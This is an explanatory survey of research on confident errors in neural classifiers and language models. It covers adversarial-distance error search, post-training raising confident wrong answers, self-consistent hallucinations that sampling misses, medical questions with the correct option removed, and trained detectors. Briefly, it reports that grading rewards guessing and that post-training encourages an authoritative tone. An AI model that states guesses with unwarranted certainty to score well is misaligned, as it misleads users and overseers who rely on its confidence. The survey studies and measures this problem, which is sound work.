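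Far from the training data, confidence can be high for a different reason. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains a result by Hein and colleagues about networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input of such a network by a large number multiplies its final features by about the same number, which raises confidence. For example, in a network without constant terms, an input with a gap of 0.5 gets 62% confidence. Multiplying that input by 10 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. The distance to the boundary also grows tenfold, so confidence and distance increase together, but the new input may look nothing like the training data.

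The same paper suggests that this probably doesn't matter much for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a digit with brighter pixels is still the same digit. It also reports a test of a digit classifier on 100 million images of random noise, and concludes that deep networks can filter out inputs that lack the features needed for their task.

Unfamiliar inputs can land far from the decision boundary. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) therefore measures two distances in a network's last layer, one to the boundaries and one to the convex hull of each class, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the class's training examples. A point far from every boundary gets high confidence even if it lies well outside every hull. On CIFAR-10, choosing the class with the nearest hull was as accurate as using the network's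 own output (94.40% and 94.37%), which shows that the hulls contain information about the classes. Despite the paper's title, its measure concerns unfamiliar inputs more than inputs with several valid answers.

### Hard inputs far from the boundary on the wrong side

Even an exact distance doesn't show whether an input is on the right side of the boundary, because misleading features can push the input far onto the wrong side. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) describes how a classifier trained on dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats. In an invented linear version, fur is +1 if light and −1 if dark, the nose is +1 if cat-like and −1 if dog-like, and a positive gap means "cat".

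| Animal | Fur | Nose | Gap = 5 × fur + nose | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cat | +1 | +1 | 6 | Cat, 99.8% |
| Dark dog | −1 | −1 | −6 | Dog, 99.8% |
| Light dog | +1 | −1 | 4 | Cat, 98% |

In the training data, fur and nose always agree, so nothing corrects the large weight on fur. The light dog ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, two thirds as far from it as the training animals. People would find the picture easy to classify. The earlier example of birds that image networks mistake for aeroplanes is similar.

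Rare subgroups cause the same problem even if the training data includes them. If 1% of the dogs were light, giving each of them a 98% probability of being a cat would add only about 0.04 to the average log loss on dogs, so training may not correct the mistake.

Training text can also be consistently wrong. If nearly every document gives the same false date for a battle, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give that date with high confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe two further causes of error. Models make false statements where they can't distinguish them from facts, and the usual grading rewards guessing. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. This can explain why a model answers without expressing doubt, but its token probabilities for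 that answer may still be low.

### Finding confident errors through adversarial distance

Bennette and colleagues used distance to find errors that confidence misses. They first calibrated three image classifiers by temperature scaling, so that ordinary overconfidence would explain as little as possible. Their search works without the correct labels:

1. For each image, find a small change that flips the prediction, using an attack that needs only the classifier's answers. Record the average change per pixel.
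2. Fit a curve showing how large this change usually is at each level of confidence.
3. Subtract the expected change from the observed one. The result is the image's adversarial distance.
4. Ask a person to label the images with the lowest values first. These are closer to the boundary than their confidence suggests.

Bennette and colleagues divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. For example, 20 predictions at 90% confidence should contain two errors, so finding eight would give a ratio of 4. They considered only predictions above 65% confidence and averaged the ratio over 1,000 random samples of 2,000 images.

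The clearest result comes from a cat-versus-dog classifier trained without any black cats. Its confidence on the test images was close to its accuracy, and other search methods found about as many errors as its confidence predicted. The adversarial search found errors at four times the predicted rate after 20 labels, and at more than twice the predicted rate after 50. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds.

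The search also did best on the other two tasks. In one, a classifier learned to tell men from women in colour photographs and then had to classify greyscale ones. Even the other methods found nearly twice as many errors as predicted, so temperature scaling had not kept the classifier calibrated on the greyscale images.

These results show that distance from the boundary can provide information that confidence doesn't, just as splitting inputs by their internal features reveals grouping loss. But the 1,000 samples all came from the same few classifiers, so they don't show how well the search would work on others. The search also looks for errors that are unusually close to the boundary for their confidence, so it would rank a misclassified image of a dog last if the image were unusually far away.

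### Confident errors under perfect calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, so Bennette and colleagues compare the number of errors with the number expected. Suppose such a model gives 1,000 answers at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Answers to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 800 | 776 | 24 | 33 |
| 62% | 200 | 124 | 76 | 2.6 |

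Reviewing the 200 uncertain answers is an efficient use of time, but it misses 24 of the 100 errors. Confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. As a model becomes more confident and more accurate, the share of errors this review misses can grow. If 950 answers were confident and 97% accurate, and 50 were uncertain and 62% accurate, we would expect 28.5 confident errors and 19 uncertain ones.

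Post-training adds many more confident errors than a calibrated model would make. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and assistant models on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the answer's length-corrected probability and counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The assistant models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models, but also a larger number of right answers at that confidence level, so the table shows errors as a share of all confident answers.

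| Model | Confident answers, base | Share wrong, base | Confident answers, assistant | Share wrong, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. All five base models stay within that limit, so their confident errors are no more common than we would expect from a calibrated model. The assistant models' error rates are two to five times the limit. The chat format explains part of the increase, but in a separate comparison of three models without that format, the assistant versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions.

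### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A language model can be confidently wrong about a fact that it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in three steps:

1. Ask a factual question several times. Keep it only if the model's answers are consistently right.
2. Put a harmless introduction before the question, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Keep the cases where the model now answers wrongly.
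3. Check whether the model's certainty exceeds a threshold, chosen to separate its right and wrong answers as well as possible.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors from the second step exceeded the threshold. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, found 9% to 43% with 56 different prompts. On one of the two question sets, different kinds of prompt shared 13% to 41% of a model's high-certainty errors, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections from its errors, so the high-certainty errors weren't random.

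These studies sometimes set a low threshold for "high certainty". In one test, the threshold for the base version of Mistral 7B was a probability of 0.5 for the first token of the answer, and about 20% of its errors exceeded that. The assistant version gives stronger evidence of confident errors, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The prompts were meant to produce errors, so these percentages don't show how common confident errors are in everyday use.

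The claim that the models had learned the answers has some independent support. In *HACK*, shifting a model's activations towards correct answers corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had consistently answered correctly, but under 8% of the errors on questions it had consistently failed.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use a looser test of knowledge. They ask each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People who know the story of Noah often answer "two". If no version produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

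However, one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For the median question in the illusion group, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. A model that guesses correctly 2% of the time has a 45% chance of at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts. Kim and colleagues also count any answer without words of doubt as confident, whatever its probability. Even so, they found a weakness in existing error detectors, which gave higher scores to answers that already expressed doubt than to errors stated without doubt.

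### Errors that repeat in every sample

Sampling more answers often fails to expose a confident error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on one dataset. Huang and colleagues selected high-confidence errors and found that 68.4% of those from assistant models recurred when they sampled again.

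In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's most likely answer. As Qwen and Llama models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Any method that relies on disagreement between samples would therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

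In the four models tested in detail, semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. Much of this drop follows from the definition. If all the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so right answers can't score lower. The drops for two other signals are more informative because neither signal measures agreement between samples. On average, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56 for token probability, and from 0.79 to 0.66 for P(True), in which the model rates its own answer.

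Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in assistant models. This drop can't apply to every kind of error, since Tan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of at least 0.82 for inconsistent errors in similar models. The two studies probably differ in how many self-consistent errors they include.

Huang and colleagues also looked inside the network for early signs of confident errors. They selected right and wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence and recorded the model's top guess after each layer. Both groups settled on their final answer only in about the last 15% of layers, along nearly the same path. The depth at which an answer settles therefore does not help detect these errors.

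### Medical questions without the right answer

A confident error is especially dangerous when no available answer is right. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing this option as abstaining, any other choice as an error, and an error with a stated confidence of about 80% or more as a confident error.

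| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Abstained, answer removed | Confidence, answer removed | Confident errors, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
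| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, but only 23% of its errors were confident, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A doctor who checked every answer below 80% confidence would catch most of GPT-5's errors and almost none of Mistral's. The published figures for Llama are inconsistent, because they list errors on 79.8% of the questions but confident errors, which are a subset of those, on 82.8%.

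The wording of the new option may make the models look worse than they are. Only the correct answer is removed from the list, and the question still contains all the information needed to work it out, so a model that knows the answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) avoids this by using "None of the other answers is correct" when it removes the answer and a "not enough information" option when it removes part of the case. The newer model Claude Opus 4.8 chose these options for 82 and 80 of 100 questions, respectively. Its prompt also included a note that such an option was present, so the better result may not be due to the model alone.

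Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information, and accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-5 was nearly calibrated without the strongest warning and slightly underconfident with it, so lowering its confidence further would have made its calibration worse.

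### Whether agreement between samples measures truth

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that the common uncertainty measures for language models are forms of clustering. Semantic entropy groups samples by meaning, and other methods link similar samples in a graph and estimate how many separate groups it contains. These methods don't use the correct answer, so they can measure only whether a model is consistent. Their conference presentation gives the example of a model that answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia. The answers are perfectly consistent but wrong, because the capital is Canberra.

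They also include P(True), arguing that it tests whether an answer falls in a high-confidence region of the model's activations. This is less convincing, because they acknowledge that it works differently, and its average AUROC of 0.66 on self-consistent errors shows that it contains some information that agreement between samples doesn't.

One objection the paper answers is that agreement works well enough in practice, since it often has a high AUROC. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate this average, and the results of Tan and colleagues support this. Chen's group proposes counting how many errors a warning system catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This test is so strict that it would allow no false alarms in the example with 1,000 answers, and a system based on confidence therefore couldn't flag even the group at 62%. It would score zero,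 although reviewing that group finds 76 errors with little effort.

A second objection is that uncertainty should describe the model, not the world. If a model has learned something false, a good measure should show high confidence, and the problem is in the training. Chen and colleagues accept this for research on models' internal states, but not for safety, where a measure has to separate right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already evaluate these measures by comparing them with whether the answers are correct.

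Chen and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem, because post-training moves probabilities away from true frequencies and encourages an authoritative tone. Their argument is supported by findings that confident errors increase after post-training and that self-consistent errors persist in larger models.

They also reject the suggestion that sensitivity to settings is useful, because a reliable measure should give stable results. Different measures also disagree about which questions are uncertain. On one set of science questions, semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of the questions in their most uncertain tenth, compared with 10% for random choices. Finally, they argue that a medical plan written as open-ended text can have many valid wordings, but the dose it recommends is still safe or unsafe.

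### Detectors, second models and retrieval

The argument doesn't apply to error detectors trained on answers marked right or wrong, because the marks bring in information from outside the model. Tan and colleagues trained such detectors on a model's activations, then added a second detector that uses the activations of another language model processing the same answer. Different models seldom repeat each other's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

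The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Detector trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Detector trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
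| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Both kinds of outside information help most with the errors that sampling misses. But the second model was always larger than the first, so part of the gain may come from the larger model having learned more. In one test on Qwen2.5 7B, a detector that used only Llama 3.1 70B reached an AUROC of 0.874, and combining it with the smaller model's own detector raised the AUROC only to 0.879. If a model that strong is available, it might be better to use it to answer the question. Small second models helped less, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845.

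*HACK* also found that trained detectors did best on confident errors. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did worse, and prompting the model to reflect did worst. Giving confident errors more weight in the detector's training improved the result by another one to five percentage points.

Without outside information, the gains are smaller. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies applied when the model answers, including self-correction and agreement between samples. None removed more than about 8% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. They had more success changing the training, by limiting how far preference optimisation could widen the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, with a tighter limit where the model was uncertain. In Mistral 7B, this cut confident errors by up to 850, or 35.3%, compared with standard training. Roughly 1,560 remained,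 far more than the base model's 97.

Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents, can supply facts it never learned, but Kim and colleagues found that confabulations were the hardest errors to correct even with external knowledge. A system that looks things up only when the model is uncertain will check the 200 answers at 62% and miss the 24 confident errors. Looking up everything would cover those too, but would take about 33 searches for each confident error.
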